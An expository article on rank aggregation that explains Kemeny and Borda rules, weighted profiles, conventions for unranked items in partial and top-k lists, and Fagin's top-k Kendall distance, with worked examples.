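# Partial and Weighted Preference Lists in Rank Aggregation

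## Rankings, pairwise counts and consensus

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. In elections, the oldest case, each voter ranks the candidates and a rule combines the ballots into a collective ranking. Hiring committees similarly combine their members' lists of applicants, and publishers of university league tables merge rankings for research, graduate employment and student satisfaction. The theory belongs to social choice, the study of how the preferences of many people can yield a joint decision.

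Textbook treatments usually start from the case in which everyone ranks every option and all rankings count equally. In practice, people often rank only some of the options, as when a voter faced with nine candidates lists three, or some rankings matter more than others, as when a traveller choosing a hotel cares more about price than about guest ratings. For the best-known aggregation rules, partial lists and weights mostly enter the calculation through the same table, which counts how many judges prefer each option to each other one.

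A *judge* is any source of an input ranking. Voters and experts are judges, and so is a criterion such as price, since sorting hotels by price also yields a ranking. Decision analysts tend to write "decision-maker" instead. The things being compared are *alternatives*, or items, and the single ranking that results is the *consensus ranking*, which need not match any judge's ranking.

### What a judge can submit

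Five alternatives, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, form ten pairs. The notation *b d a c e* means the ranking with *b* at the top and *e* at the bottom, and curly brackets enclose tied alternatives.

| Form | Example | How to read it | Pairs it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | *b d a c e* | every alternative has a place of its own | 10 |
| Bucket order | *b* {*a d*} {*c e*} | *a* and *d* tie behind *b*; *c* and *e* tie for last | 8 |
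| Top-k list (here k = 2) | *b d* | *b* is best and *d* next; *a*, *c* and *e* have no rank | 7 |
| Incomplete ranking | *d a e* | *d* beats *a* and *a* beats *e*; *b* and *c* are absent | 3 |

The last two rows look alike but mean different things. A judge who writes a top-2 list places *b* and *d* above every item left out. A judge who writes *d a e* as an incomplete ranking may never have come across *b*, which could belong anywhere. A bucket order differs from both because a tie between *a* and *d* means that the judge compared them and found them equal. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) call such a tie a "positive statement of agreement", a phrase they take from Emond and Mason. A missing item implies no such agreement, and how a rule should count it is a separate problem.

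### Counting pairs

For any two alternatives x and y, let $N(x,y)$ be the number of judges who place x above y or, if the judges carry weights, their total weight. The *pairwise tally* is the table of these numbers. The *margin* of x over y is $N(x,y)-N(y,x)$, so a 3–2 vote gives a margin of 1. Another measure of a majority's strength, *winning votes*, counts only the support for the preferred side, here 3. If every judge orders every pair, the two sides always add up to the same total, so the majority with more winning votes also has the larger margin. With partial lists, the total can differ from pair to pair, and the two measures can disagree. For example, a 30–25 majority has more winning votes than a 20–5 majority but a smaller margin, 5 compared with 15.

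A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote.

Two rules recur throughout the subject. The *Borda rule* gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it, adds the points over the judges and sorts by the totals. The *Kemeny rule* returns the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the judges' rankings, with each distance multiplied by the judge's weight. The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The distance between *a b c* and *b c a* is 2, because they disagree on the order of *a* and *b* and of *a* and *c* but agree that *b* beats *c*. The distance equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, so it is also called swap distance.

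### Five judges, two answers

Three judges rank *a b c* and two rank *b c a*. The tally, with the support for the row alternative over the column alternative in each cell, looks like this:

| | over *a* | over *b* | over *c* | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| *b* | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| *c* | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

*a* beats both *b* and *c* by 3–2, and *b* beats *c* by 5–0, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny ranking is whichever of the six possible orders has the fewest disagreements with the judges, counted pair by pair.

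| Possible consensus | Dissent on *a*, *b* | Dissent on *a*, *c* | Dissent on *b*, *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a b c* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| *b a c* | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| *b c a* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| *a c b* | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| *c a b* | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| *c b a* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny's method returns *a b c*, with a score of 4. Summing the distances gives the same score, since three judges are at distance 0 from *a b c* and two are at distance 2.

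Borda's method gives a different ranking, *b a c*. Each of the three judges in the larger group gives *a* two points and *b* one, and each of the other two gives *b* two points, *c* one and *a* none. The totals are 7 for *b*, 6 for *a* and 2 for *c*. These are the row totals of the tally, because the points a judge gives an alternative equal the number of pairs it wins on that judge's list.

Borda puts *b* first because *b* beats *c* unanimously. Without *c*, Borda has *a* ahead by 3 points to 2. Whether *b* comes first therefore depends on an alternative that no judge prefers to *b*, which critics of Borda regard as a serious fault. A defender can reply that *c* does supply information, since two judges put *a* below even *c* and nobody places *b* last. Kemeny takes account of a low placement of *a* only through the pairs that *a* loses, and majorities of 3–2 are enough for it to rank *a*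 first.

The Kemeny rule puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. If the winner were ranked lower, moving it to the top would change only its order relative to the alternatives above it. A majority prefers the winner to each of those alternatives, so the move would reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the votes.

Often there is no such alternative. In a *majority cycle*, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) gives an example with four candidates and three voters, who submit *a b c d*, *c a d b* and *b c d a*. These votes produce the cycle above, with each majority 2–1, and *a*, *b* and *c* all beat *d*. Every ranking must override at least one majority in the cycle. Since the three are equally strong, the rankings *a b c d*, *b c a d* and *c a b d* tie for the lowest cost, which is 6. If one majority in the cycle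 were weaker than the other two, Kemeny would override that one. Weights on the judges can make one majority weaker than another, and can also create or remove a cycle.

### Where the rules come from

Jean-Charles de Borda read his method to the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris in 1770. The Marquis de Condorcet, a fellow member, proposed instead that a group should choose the alternative that beats every other in pairwise votes. His proposal left open what to do when no such alternative exists. John Kemeny introduced the distance rule in 1959. Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell then proved that only one measure of distance between rankings, ties included, satisfies a short set of axioms, one of which is that renaming the alternatives must leave distances unchanged.

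*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick 1977; journal version 1978) established the Kemeny rule's standing in social choice by showing that it is the only rule with three properties. It is neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike. It is consistent, meaning that if two committees meeting separately arrive at the same ranking, they keep it when they meet together. It also respects majorities between neighbours, meaning that it never places y immediately above x when most judges prefer x to y. In the cycle above, each of the three tied rankings overrides a majority, but only between candidates who are not next to each other. Borda's rule is neutral and consistent but can violate the majority condition. Changing its scale of points would not fix this, since Young and Levenglick show that with three or more alternatives no rule that awards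 points by position always picks the Condorcet winner.

### Why the tally is enough

The cost table for the five judges used nothing but the tally. This holds in general. The cost of an output ranking r adds up, over the judges, the pairs on which each judge disagrees with r. Adding up pair by pair instead gives the same sum:

$$\text{cost}(r)=\sum_{j} w_j\,d(r_j,r)=\sum_{x \text{ above } y \text{ in } r} N(y,x)$$

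Here $r_j$ is the ranking of judge j, $w_j$ is the judge's weight and d is the Kendall distance. The cost can be computed from the entries $N(y,x)$ without the individual rankings. For complete rankings, the margins are also enough, because the cost is half the difference between the total number of judgements and the sum of the margins along r. Five judges comparing three pairs make 15 judgements, and the margins along *a b c* are 1, 1 and 5, so the cost is (15 − 7)/2 = 4.

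Romano and colleagues base their whole treatment on a table of pairwise scores, the combined input matrix of Emond and Mason, whose entries are weighted sums over the judges. For ten alternatives, the table has 90 off-diagonal entries however many judges vote. Finding the best ranking is harder, because ten alternatives allow 3,628,800 complete rankings.

Partial lists and weights change the numbers in the pairwise table but not the rule or the procedure. Suppose one of the two judges who ranked *b c a* submits only the top-1 list *b*. That list still places *b* above both *a* and *c*, but it no longer orders *c* against *a*. If the unordered pair counts for neither side, support for *c* over *a* drops from 2 to 1, no other entry changes, and the total disagreement with *a b c* drops from 4 to 3. Kemeny's rule still returns *a b c*. If instead both judges submit full lists and each has double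 weight, *a* loses to both *b* and *c* by 3–4, and *b* beats *c* by 7–0. Kemeny's rule then returns *b c a*, with a total disagreement of 6, against 7 for *b a c* and 8 for *a b c*.

The distance of Kemeny and Snell counts a pair that one ranking orders and the other ties as half a reversal, so a judge who ties x and y does not change the margin between them. With this convention, if no judge reports a tie, the consensus never needs one. If a consensus ranking has a tied group, we can put its members in some order, then in the reverse order. For each pair in the group, the total distances to the judges' rankings under the two orders average to the total distance under the tie, so at least one of the two orders is as close to the judges' rankings as the tied group, or closer.

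Other rules can need information from the ballots that the pairwise tally omits. Kemeny also proposed minimising the sum of squared distances, a rule revived by Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*. Two judges who submit *a b c* and *c b a* split 1–1 on every pair, and so do two judges who submit *a c b* and *b c a*. Under Kemeny's main rule, all six rankings tie in both cases. Under the squared rule, *a b c* is among the winners for the second pair of ballots but not for the first, where it is at distance 3 from one of the judges. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) studies another extension, which also compares rankings on sets of three or more alternatives and differs from every method that uses only majority margins.

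### Four places for a weight

A judge's weight is how much that judge's ranking should count. In a *weighted profile*, the usual formal set-up, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, points out that a weight can represent either the importance of a criterion or the share of voters who submitted a ranking, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. If sorting hotels by price gives *a b c* and sorting them by rating gives *b c a*, and a traveller weights price at 60% and rating at 40%, each tally is the five judges' tally divided by five.

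A weight on a pair expresses how much it matters to order that pair correctly. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) includes a version in which the penalty for reversing two items is the gap between their scores, so swapping items with nearly equal scores adds little. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) describes sorting candidates into classes and giving a swap within a class a smaller penalty than a swap between classes. In both cases, the weight multiplies both entries for the pair in the tally.

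A weight on an item expresses how much it matters to place that item correctly, whatever it is compared with. The standard motivation is search engines, where misplacing a highly relevant document does more harm than misplacing an irrelevant one. In *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation*, Carmel, Das and Nguyen (2026) penalize each reversed pair by the average of its two items' weights, so reversing documents of weights 9 and 1 adds a penalty of 5. Item weights used this way are equivalent to pair weights and go into the table the same way.

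Position weights set how much more an error near the top of a ranking counts than one near the bottom. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives the example of university rankings, where exchanging the top two may matter more than exchanging the universities at ranks 99 and 100. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* adds both position weights and item weights to the Kendall distance. Position weights are harder to include in the pairwise tally than the other weights. If the weight depends only on where the judge placed the two items, each judge can still add a fixed amount to the table. If it also depends on where the consensus places them, the penalty for a pair changes with the candidate ranking, so a single table computed in advance cannot record it.

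## What leaving an item off a list means

Weights determine how much a comparison adds to the pairwise table, but with a partial list, someone must first decide whether the judge made a comparison at all. A film critic who ranks eight of the year's releases may have disliked the rest or never seen them, and the list looks the same either way. Romano and colleagues set out three conventions for counting pairs that involve an unranked item, and the choice among them can reverse the consensus ranking.

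### Three conventions

Under the *missing* convention, an unranked item is one the judge did not evaluate. A pair counts only if the judge ranked both items.

Under the *tied-last* convention, the unranked items share last place. Every pair counts, and two unranked items count as a tie.

Under the *open-tail* convention, every ranked item beats every unranked one, but a pair of unranked items adds nothing, since the judge never said how they compare.

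The top-2 list *b d* over the five alternatives *a* to *e* shows the difference. One pair has both items on the list, six have one, and three have neither.

| Convention | Both ranked (1 pair) | One ranked (6 pairs) | Neither ranked (3 pairs) | Pairs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing (convention 1) | counts | ignored | ignored | 1 |
| Tied last (convention 2) | counts | ranked item wins | counts as a tie | 10 |
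| Open tail (convention 3) | counts | ranked item wins | ignored | 7 |

All three fit into one formula, for the combined input matrix:

$$c_{ij}=\sum_{h} w_h\, I_{ij}^{(h)}\, x_{ij}^{(h)}$$

The sum runs over the judges' rankings, and $w_h$ is the weight of ranking h. The score $x_{ij}^{(h)}$ is 1 if ranking h puts item i above or level with item j, and −1 if it puts i below j. The indicator $I_{ij}^{(h)}$ is 1 if the pair counts for that judge and 0 otherwise. If no counted pair is a tie, $c_{ij}$ is the margin of i over j. Each counted tie adds its weight to both $c_{ij}$ and $c_{ji}$, because a tie scores 1 in both directions.

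Changing the convention changes only the indicator, so Romano and colleagues treat the handling of unranked items as a choice about the matrix alone.

The ideas are older than this formula. Edward Emond and David Mason, who introduced the matrix, used the missing convention in a technical report of 2000 and an article of 2002. Computer scientists usually treat unranked items as tied last. Mathieu and Mauras (2018), in *How to aggregate Top-lists*, define a top-list so that all unranked elements tie for last. Emond and Mason also came close to the open tail in their 2002 article, where they noted that a judge can rank one group of items ahead of another without ranking or tying the items within each group.

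Douglas Critchlow had reached the same result differently in 1985, by treating a partial ranking as the set of all complete rankings compatible with it. The top-2 list *a b* over four items is compatible with *a b c d* and *a b d c*. Averaging the scores of these two rankings gives 1 for *a* over *c*, because both rank *a* higher, and 0 for *c* over *d*, because their opposite scores cancel. Under the open-tail convention, the list adds these same values to the matrix. Romano and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously developed the convention for the Kemeny rule or compared it with the other two.

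### Seven short lists and three long ones

Seven judges list only *a b*, and three list *c a b*. All ten put *a* ahead of *b*, so the only question is where *c* belongs.

| Pair | Missing | Tied last or open tail |
|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| *a* against *c* | 0–3 | 7–3 |
| *b* against *c* | 0–3 | 7–3 |
| Kemeny ranking | *c a b* | *a b c* |
| Total disagreement | 0 | 6 |

Under the missing convention, the seven short lists give no information about *c*. The three judges who ranked *c* all put it first, so the ranking *c a b* contradicts no judge. Under the tied-last and open-tail conventions, each short list counts as a vote against *c*, so *c* loses 7–3 to both *a* and *b*. These two conventions give the same result here because each short list omits only one item, so there is no pair of unranked items on which they could differ.

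Either answer can be right, depending on why the critics left *c* off. If the alternatives are restaurants and seven of the ten critics have never eaten at *c*, then *c a b* better summarizes what the critics know. If all ten have eaten at all three and were asked to list the ones they would recommend, then seven of them chose not to recommend *c*, which favors the other answer.

Both readings also have a weakness. Under the missing convention, *c* would still come first if only one judge had ranked it and seven hundred short lists had left it off, because those lists don't count in comparisons with *c* and a 1–0 majority is enough. Under the other two conventions, *c* could never come first while short lists outnumber long ones, however good it is.

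### When two of the conventions must agree

Tied last and open tail differ only in how they treat pairs in which the judge ranked neither item. If the consensus cannot contain ties, this difference does not affect the result.

The Kemeny ranking is the output that maximises the sum of $c_{ij}\,y_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs, where $y_{ij}$ is the output's own score: 1 if it puts i above or level with j, and −1 if it puts i below. Write $c_{ij}$ for the open-tail entries and $u_{ij}$ for the total weight of the judges who left out both items, which is simply a head count if every judge weighs 1. Under tied last, each of these judges scores a tie and so adds 1 in both directions, which makes the entries $c_{ij}+u_{ij}$. For any given output, let $S_{\text{open}}$ and $S_{\text{last}}$ be the sums of entry times score under the open-tail and tied-last conventions. Then:

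$$S_{\text{last}}=S_{\text{open}}+2\sum_{\text{pairs tied in the output}} u_{ij}$$

If the output puts i above j, then $y_{ij}$ is 1 and $y_{ji}$ is −1, so the two copies of $u_{ij}$ cancel. If the output ties them, both scores are 1 and the copies add up. An output without ties therefore has the same total under both conventions, so the best ranking without ties is also the same.

Once ties are allowed, the last term is a bonus for tying items that many judges left out. Suppose seven judges list *a b* and three list *a b c*, with *d* on nobody's list. The only evidence about *c* and *d* comes from the three judges who preferred *c*. Under the open-tail convention, the consensus is *a b c d*, which contradicts no one. Under the tied-last convention, each of the seven short lists counts as ranking *c* and *d* equal. Placing *c* above *d* then adds a penalty of half a reversal for each of these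 seven lists, 3.5 in all, while tying the two adds half a reversal for each of the other three, 1.5 in all. The consensus becomes *a b* {*c d*}, because the seven judges who listed neither item outvote the three who preferred *c*.

By the same sum, if the judges' lists contain no ties of their own, treating unlisted items as tied last favours a tie between two items, considered on their own, whenever the judges who ranked neither outnumber the margin among the rest. Pairs of rarely ranked items have small margins and many judges who ranked neither, so these items end up in one large tied group at the bottom, regardless of how the judges who did rank them placed them.

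For AAMAS 2015, a conference on autonomous agents, 201 reviewers bid on 613 papers by marking each one yes, maybe or no, or giving no answer. Romano and colleagues counted "no answer" as a separate category, so no items are formally missing, but most reviewers put most papers there and thereby tied them. Every entry of the matrix is positive, between 111 and 201. With no constraint on the output, the unique Kemeny consensus ties all 613 papers. To get a usable result, the researchers had to require a particular form of output, such as a top-10 list.

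### Films that people liked and films that people saw

The largest test of the conventions uses MovieLens 1M, in which 6,040 users gave 3,706 films a total of 1,000,209 ratings of one to five stars. Romano and colleagues turned each user's ratings into a bucket order of the films that user had rated, then computed one consensus top-10 list under the missing convention and another under the tied-last convention. Users supplied only 4.5% of the possible ratings, and no user had rated both films in 18% of the pairs.

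| Place | Unrated films missing | Unrated films tied last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Godfather* | *American Beauty* |
| 2 | *The Shawshank Redemption* | *Star Wars IV* |
| 3 | *Schindler's List* | *Star Wars V* |
| 4 | *Star Wars IV* | *Saving Private Ryan* |
| 5 | *The Usual Suspects* | *The Silence of the Lambs* |
| 6 | *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | *The Matrix* |
| 7 | *The Silence of the Lambs* | *Star Wars VI* |
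| 8 | *American Beauty* | *Terminator 2* |
| 9 | *The Sixth Sense* | *Back to the Future* |
| 10 | *Star Wars V* | *Jurassic Park* |

The lists share four films. The list on the right consists of the ten films with the most ratings, because under tied last, being watched adds far more to a film's score than being liked. An average user rated about 166 films, so even a film that user gave one star beats about 3,540 others.

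The list on the left is the same whether the researchers use the 1,000 most-rated films or all 3,706. None of the ten films with the highest average ratings appears in either column. Those films have very few ratings, and Romano and colleagues explain that each pair of films counts once for each user who rated both, so a few enthusiasts cannot lift a film into the top ten.

That protection depends on the form of the output as well as on the convention. In the example of the ten judges, the missing convention puts *c* first in a complete ranking, but *a* first if the output has to be a top-1 list, with the other two items tied behind the winner. The list *a* {*b c*} costs 4.5, because each of the three judges who ranked *c* first adds 1 for the reversal of *a* and *c* and 0.5 for the tie between *b* and *c*. The list *c* {*a b*} costs 5, because all ten judges prefer *a* to *b* and each adds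 0.5 for the tie. An item earns a place on a short list by winning many comparisons, but a complete ranking has room for every item, and one that only three judges favor can come first.

The rank correlation that Romano and colleagues report is misleading here if taken at face value. It runs from −1, for complete disagreement with the judges, to 1, for complete agreement. For all 3,706 films, the tied-last top ten scores 0.92 and the missing-convention top ten scores 0.0014, but neither score is a good guide to the quality of the list. The first is high because most users had seen neither film in most pairs, which makes those pairs ties, and the consensus ties nearly all of them too. The second is low because it is averaged over all pairs, including the 99.5% that did not count. On the counted pairs alone, the missing-convention list scores 0.30.

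### Sushi, disasters and song contests

The sushi data come from 5,000 respondents, each of whom scored 10 of 100 kinds of sushi from 0 to 4. Romano and colleagues asked for a consensus in exactly five groups. When unscored sushi are treated as missing, the top group has 44 kinds, the next has 53, and the last three kinds each have their own group. When unscored sushi are treated as tied last, the four kinds scored by the most respondents take the first four groups, and the other 96 share the last. Each respondent leaves 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs unranked, and treating unscored sushi as tied last counts each of these pairs as a vote for a tie. The top four places reflect how often respondents scored those kinds in the survey, rather than how much they liked them.

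In both sets of ratings, the judges had not evaluated most of the items. By contrast, respondents to Eurobarometer 55.2, a survey of the 15 countries then in the European Union, read all the options as one set. In May and June 2001, they were asked which of seven sources they would trust most, second most and third most to explain the reasons for a major disaster in their area. The 12,765 respondents who named three sources each gave a top-3 list, and leaving a source off that list was a judgement about it.

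The best top-3 list under both tied last and open tail is scientists, then environmental protection associations, then doctors. Simpler methods also give that list, whether they count first mentions, count total mentions, or award 3, 2 and 1 points. When Romano and colleagues asked for three groups instead, the two conventions gave different results.

| Consensus in three groups | Agreement, tied last | Agreement, open tail |
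|---|---|---|
| scientists; environmental associations and doctors; the other four | 0.4742 | 0.4320 |
| scientists, environmental associations and doctors; journalists, consumer organisations and government; companies | 0.3973 | 0.4492 |

The best-scoring grouping depends on the convention. The open-tail version separates companies from the rest as the least trusted source. The evidence comes from respondents who named exactly one of two sources, such as companies and journalists, since their choice shows which they trusted more. Tied last obscures this evidence because it counts everyone who named neither as having declared them equal. A public body that wanted to know whom not to put in front of the cameras would have learned it only from the open-tail analysis.

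The five members of each national jury in the Eurovision Song Contest rank every song in a show except their own country's, which they are not allowed to rank. Romano and colleagues used the rankings from 18 shows between 2016 and 2022, with 16 to 26 songs and 75 to 215 jurors per show. They treated the song from a juror's own country as missing, because last place would mean the juror thought it the worst. Their consensus top-10 lists shared eight to ten songs with the lists from the official points system and had the same winner in 16 of the 18 shows.

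The principle is sound, but in a full contest it doesn't change the margin between any two songs. If all jurors ranked their own country's song last, each song in a pair would get five votes against it from its own jury, and these would cancel. The convention matters when some national juries are missing from the data, as they were in the finals of 2019 and 2022 and in one semi-final of 2022 because the organisers had annulled their votes. Under tied last, the song of such a country would avoid its five automatic last places and gain five votes against every song whose jury was present.

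### What the judge knew

Treating omitted items as missing suits a judge who did not evaluate them. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, call this the neutral treatment and contrast it with the top-k treatment, which ties the unranked items at place k + 1. They consider large evaluations, such as the review of research proposals, where organisers give each judge a subset. Limited time, limited expertise and conflicts of interest make this necessary, and judges also become less objective and more frustrated as the number of alternatives grows.

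Treating unlisted items as tied for last in such a case lets the assignment of work decide the outcome. If five of twenty reviewers read proposal *p* and the other fifteen read proposal *q*, then *q* beats *p* by 15–5 however highly the five rank *p*, although no reviewer has read both. A paper with four conflicted reviewers would be at a similar disadvantage against a paper with none, and the disadvantage would not cancel out as it does in a song contest.

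The opposite mistake is to treat a genuine top-k list as if the judge had not seen the rest. In the Eurobarometer question, each answer orders 15 of the 21 pairs of sources, and the missing convention would keep only the three pairs among the chosen sources. The 12 it would discard, which place chosen sources above unchosen ones, are more informative. Without them, a source that very few people name, but which those few put first, would win all its counted comparisons and go to the top of a complete ranking, like *c* in the ten-judge example, because being left off most lists would not count against it.

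The evidence favours open tail over tied last for nearly all top-k lists, since a judge asked for three names has not been asked whether the others are equal. Tied last is appropriate when the judge did mean a tie, as when a selection panel shortlists three applicants and treats the rest as equally rejected. It is also harmless, and often simpler, when the consensus has to be a strict ranking.

Often the list does not show which case applies. A voter who lists three of nine candidates may know and dislike the other six or may never have heard of them. No search engine covers the whole web, as *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001) points out, so a page missing from an engine's top ten may have scored badly or may not be in its index. If the index is available, the missing pages need not all be treated the same way. The indicator in the matrix depends on the judge and the pair, so an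 unlisted page that is in the index can lose to the ten listed ones, while a page outside the index is left out of the count. The same works for reviewers if someone recorded which proposals each reviewer received.

Discarding partial lists is rarely an option. In the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, only 5,738 of 15,449 ballots ranked all the candidates, so counting only complete ballots would ignore 63% of the voters.

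Users can adopt a convention for missing items from their software without noticing. ConsRank is an R package that computes Kemeny rankings. According to its manual (D'Ambrosio, 2026), the function for the Kemeny distance stops with an error if a rank is missing. The user has to complete the list first, and the manual's example turns the ranks 1, 2, missing, missing into 1, 2, 3, 3, which ties the missing items for last place. A user who wants another convention can build the combined input matrix separately and pass it to the package's consensus functions in place of the rankings.

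There is still little systematic evidence on which convention recovers the true ranking when it is known. In *A unifying rank aggregation framework to suitably and efficiently aggregate any kind*, Andrieu, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues (2023) put several versions of the Kemeny score for incomplete rankings with ties into one framework and tested them on real data and on synthetic data modelled on real-world scenarios. They found that the suitable version depends on the context. Romano and colleagues, whose film and survey results show how much the choice can matter, list a full comparison of the conventions as an open problem.

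### Estimating the comparisons nobody made

One can also estimate the missing comparisons from Critchlow's set of compatible rankings. For a top-k list, this adds nothing to the open tail, because the unranked items come after the ranked ones and their order averages out. The same does not hold for an incomplete ranking, where an absent item can go anywhere.

Take the list *a b* again, from a judge who has never come across *c*. Three complete rankings are compatible with it: *c a b*, *a c b* and *a b c*. *a* beats *c* in two of them, and *b* beats *c* in one. If the three are equally likely, the judge supplies two-thirds of a vote for *a* over *c* and one-third for *c* over *a*, and one-third for *b* over *c* and two-thirds for *c* over *b*. This method lies between the missing convention, which adds no votes to either pair, and the tied-last convention, which adds a whole vote against *c*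 in both. In general, the item in place r of a list of k items beats an absent item in k + 1 − r of the k + 1 positions the absent item could take.

With seven lists *a b* and three lists *c a b*, item *c* now beats *a* by 5⅓ to 4⅔ and *b* by 7⅔ to 2⅓. The consensus is narrowly *c a b*, the same as under the missing convention. With ten short lists instead of seven, *a* leads *c* by 6⅔ to 6⅓ and the consensus is *a c b*, an order that none of the three conventions produces. The estimate uses the high place of *a* on all the short lists as evidence against *c*, which the missing convention cannot do.

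This approach assumes that an absent item is as likely to belong in one place as in another, which no list can confirm. The assumption fails when people skip films they expect to dislike, and the estimate then ranks those films too high. Treating absent items as missing has a related problem, because it ignores what the choice to skip an item could show about people's preferences.

Averaging over completions also treats each judge in isolation, which can miss information available from combining their preferences. Chebotarev and Shamis give an example with nine judges and four alternatives in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*. Three judges know only *a* and *b*, and prefer *a*. Three others know *a* and *c* and find them equal, and the last three know *b* and *d* and find those equal. No judge has compared *c* with *d*, but *c* is plausibly better because it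 tied with *a*, while *d* tied with the weaker *b*. Chebotarev and Shamis compare this to sport, where a result against a strong team is worth more than the same result against a weak one.

They turn the intuition into an axiom, *self-consistent monotonicity*. If, match by match, one alternative did at least as well as another against opponents that the method scores at least as high, then its score must be at least as high. Its score must be strictly higher if any of those results was better or any of those opponents scored higher. No method that treats all judges alike and all alternatives alike can satisfy the axiom on incomplete data if it scores each judge's comparisons separately and then combines the scores. In the example, such a method must give *c* and *d* the same score, since each has three draws in mirror-image positions. The axiom then requires their opponents *a* and *b* to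 have equal scores. But *a* beat *b* three times, so the axiom also requires *a* to score higher, which is a contradiction.

Some methods that work from the combined results also break the axiom. T. H. Wei's procedure makes an alternative's score proportional to the summed scores of the opponents it has beaten, with a draw counting half. A loss and a missing comparison both add nothing to the score, so two alternatives with the same wins and draws score equally even if one has an extra loss. Maria Hasse proposed subtracting a separately computed loss score, but Chebotarev and Shamis prove that every procedure in the broad class that combines win scores and loss scores in this way breaks the axiom.

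The Kemeny rule under the missing convention handles their example well, provided that the output may contain ties. The ranking {*a c*} {*b d*} is the only one that agrees with all nine judges. It places *c* above *d* although the table has no entry for that pair, because the other comparisons require that order. If the output has to be strict, the rule cannot decide between *c* and *d*. Each of the six judges who reported a draw then adds half a reversal to the total, whichever item of the pair is placed higher. All twelve strict rankings with *a* above *b* therefore tie at a total of 3, and half of them put *d* above *c*.

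## Distances between top-k lists

A search company may want to measure how much a software change altered the first page of results. Anyone looking for a consensus top-10 list has to measure how far each candidate list is from every judge's top 10. The Kendall distance cannot be applied directly to either problem, because it requires two rankings of the same items. The lists 1 2 3 4 and 5 4 2 6, for example, share only items 2 and 4, so each list ranks two items that the other does not.

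Simple ways of adapting distances between full rankings to top-k lists have flaws. Dropping the items that the lists do not share puts 1 2 3 4 and 4 5 6 7 at distance 0, because only item 4 remains and there are no pairs to compare. Counting only the number of shared items treats a top-10 list and its reversal as identical. Extending both lists to include every item that could have been ranked is impossible for search results, because nobody knows which pages an engine might have returned, or even how many there are.

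*Comparing top k lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) compares two lists over the items that appear on at least one of them. Since each list ranks its own items above those it omits, both lists order most pairs of these items.

### Four cases and one free number

Take two items i and j from the combined set. The penalty for the pair depends on where the two items appear.

1. Both lists contain both items. The penalty is 0 if the lists put them in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders.
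2. One list contains both items and the other contains only i. The list with only i places i above j. The penalty is 0 if the list with both items agrees and 1 if it has j above i.
3. One list contains only i and the other only j. They place the two items in opposite orders, so the penalty is 1.
4. One list contains both items and the other contains neither. One list gives an order and the other gives none. The penalty is p, a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

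Fagin and colleagues call the pairs in case 4 *special pairs*. The *Kendall distance with penalty parameter p* is the sum of the penalties over all pairs:

$$K^{(p)}(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\sum_{\{i,j\}}\bar K^{(p)}_{ij}(\tau_1,\tau_2)$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two lists and $\bar K^{(p)}_{ij}$ is the penalty for items i and j. The lists 1 2 3 4 and 5 4 2 6 contain six different items, which form 15 pairs.

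| Pair | Case | On 1 2 3 4 | On 5 4 2 6 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 above 4 | 4 above 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 above 2 | 2 above 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 above 4 | 4 above 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 above 3 | 2 above 3 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 above 4 | 4 above 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 2 above 5 | 5 above 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 above 5 | 5 above 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 2 above 6 | 2 above 6 | 0 |
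| 4 and 6 | 2 | 4 above 6 | 4 above 6 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 | 1 above 5 | 5 above 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 6 | 3 | 1 above 6 | 6 above 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 above 5 | 5 above 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 3 above 6 | 6 above 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 above 3 | no order | p |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | no order | 5 above 6 | p |

The penalties add up to 10 + 2p. Fagin and colleagues also give a formula that avoids listing the pairs. Let k be the length of the lists and z the number of shared items. Let Z be the set of shared items, S the items found only on $\tau_1$ and T those found only on $\tau_2$, and write $\tau(j)$ for the place of item j on list $\tau$. Then:

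$$K^{(p)}=(k-z)\big((2+p)k-pz+1-p\big)+r_Z-\sum_{j\in S}\tau_1(j)-\sum_{j\in T}\tau_2(j)$$

The term $r_Z$ is the number of pairs within Z that the two lists put in opposite order. In the example, k is 4, z is 2 and $r_Z$ is 1. Items 1 and 3 are in places 1 and 3 on their list, which sum to 4, and items 5 and 6 are in places 1 and 4 on theirs, which sum to 5. The formula gives 2(9 + p) + 1 − 4 − 5 = 10 + 2p, as before.

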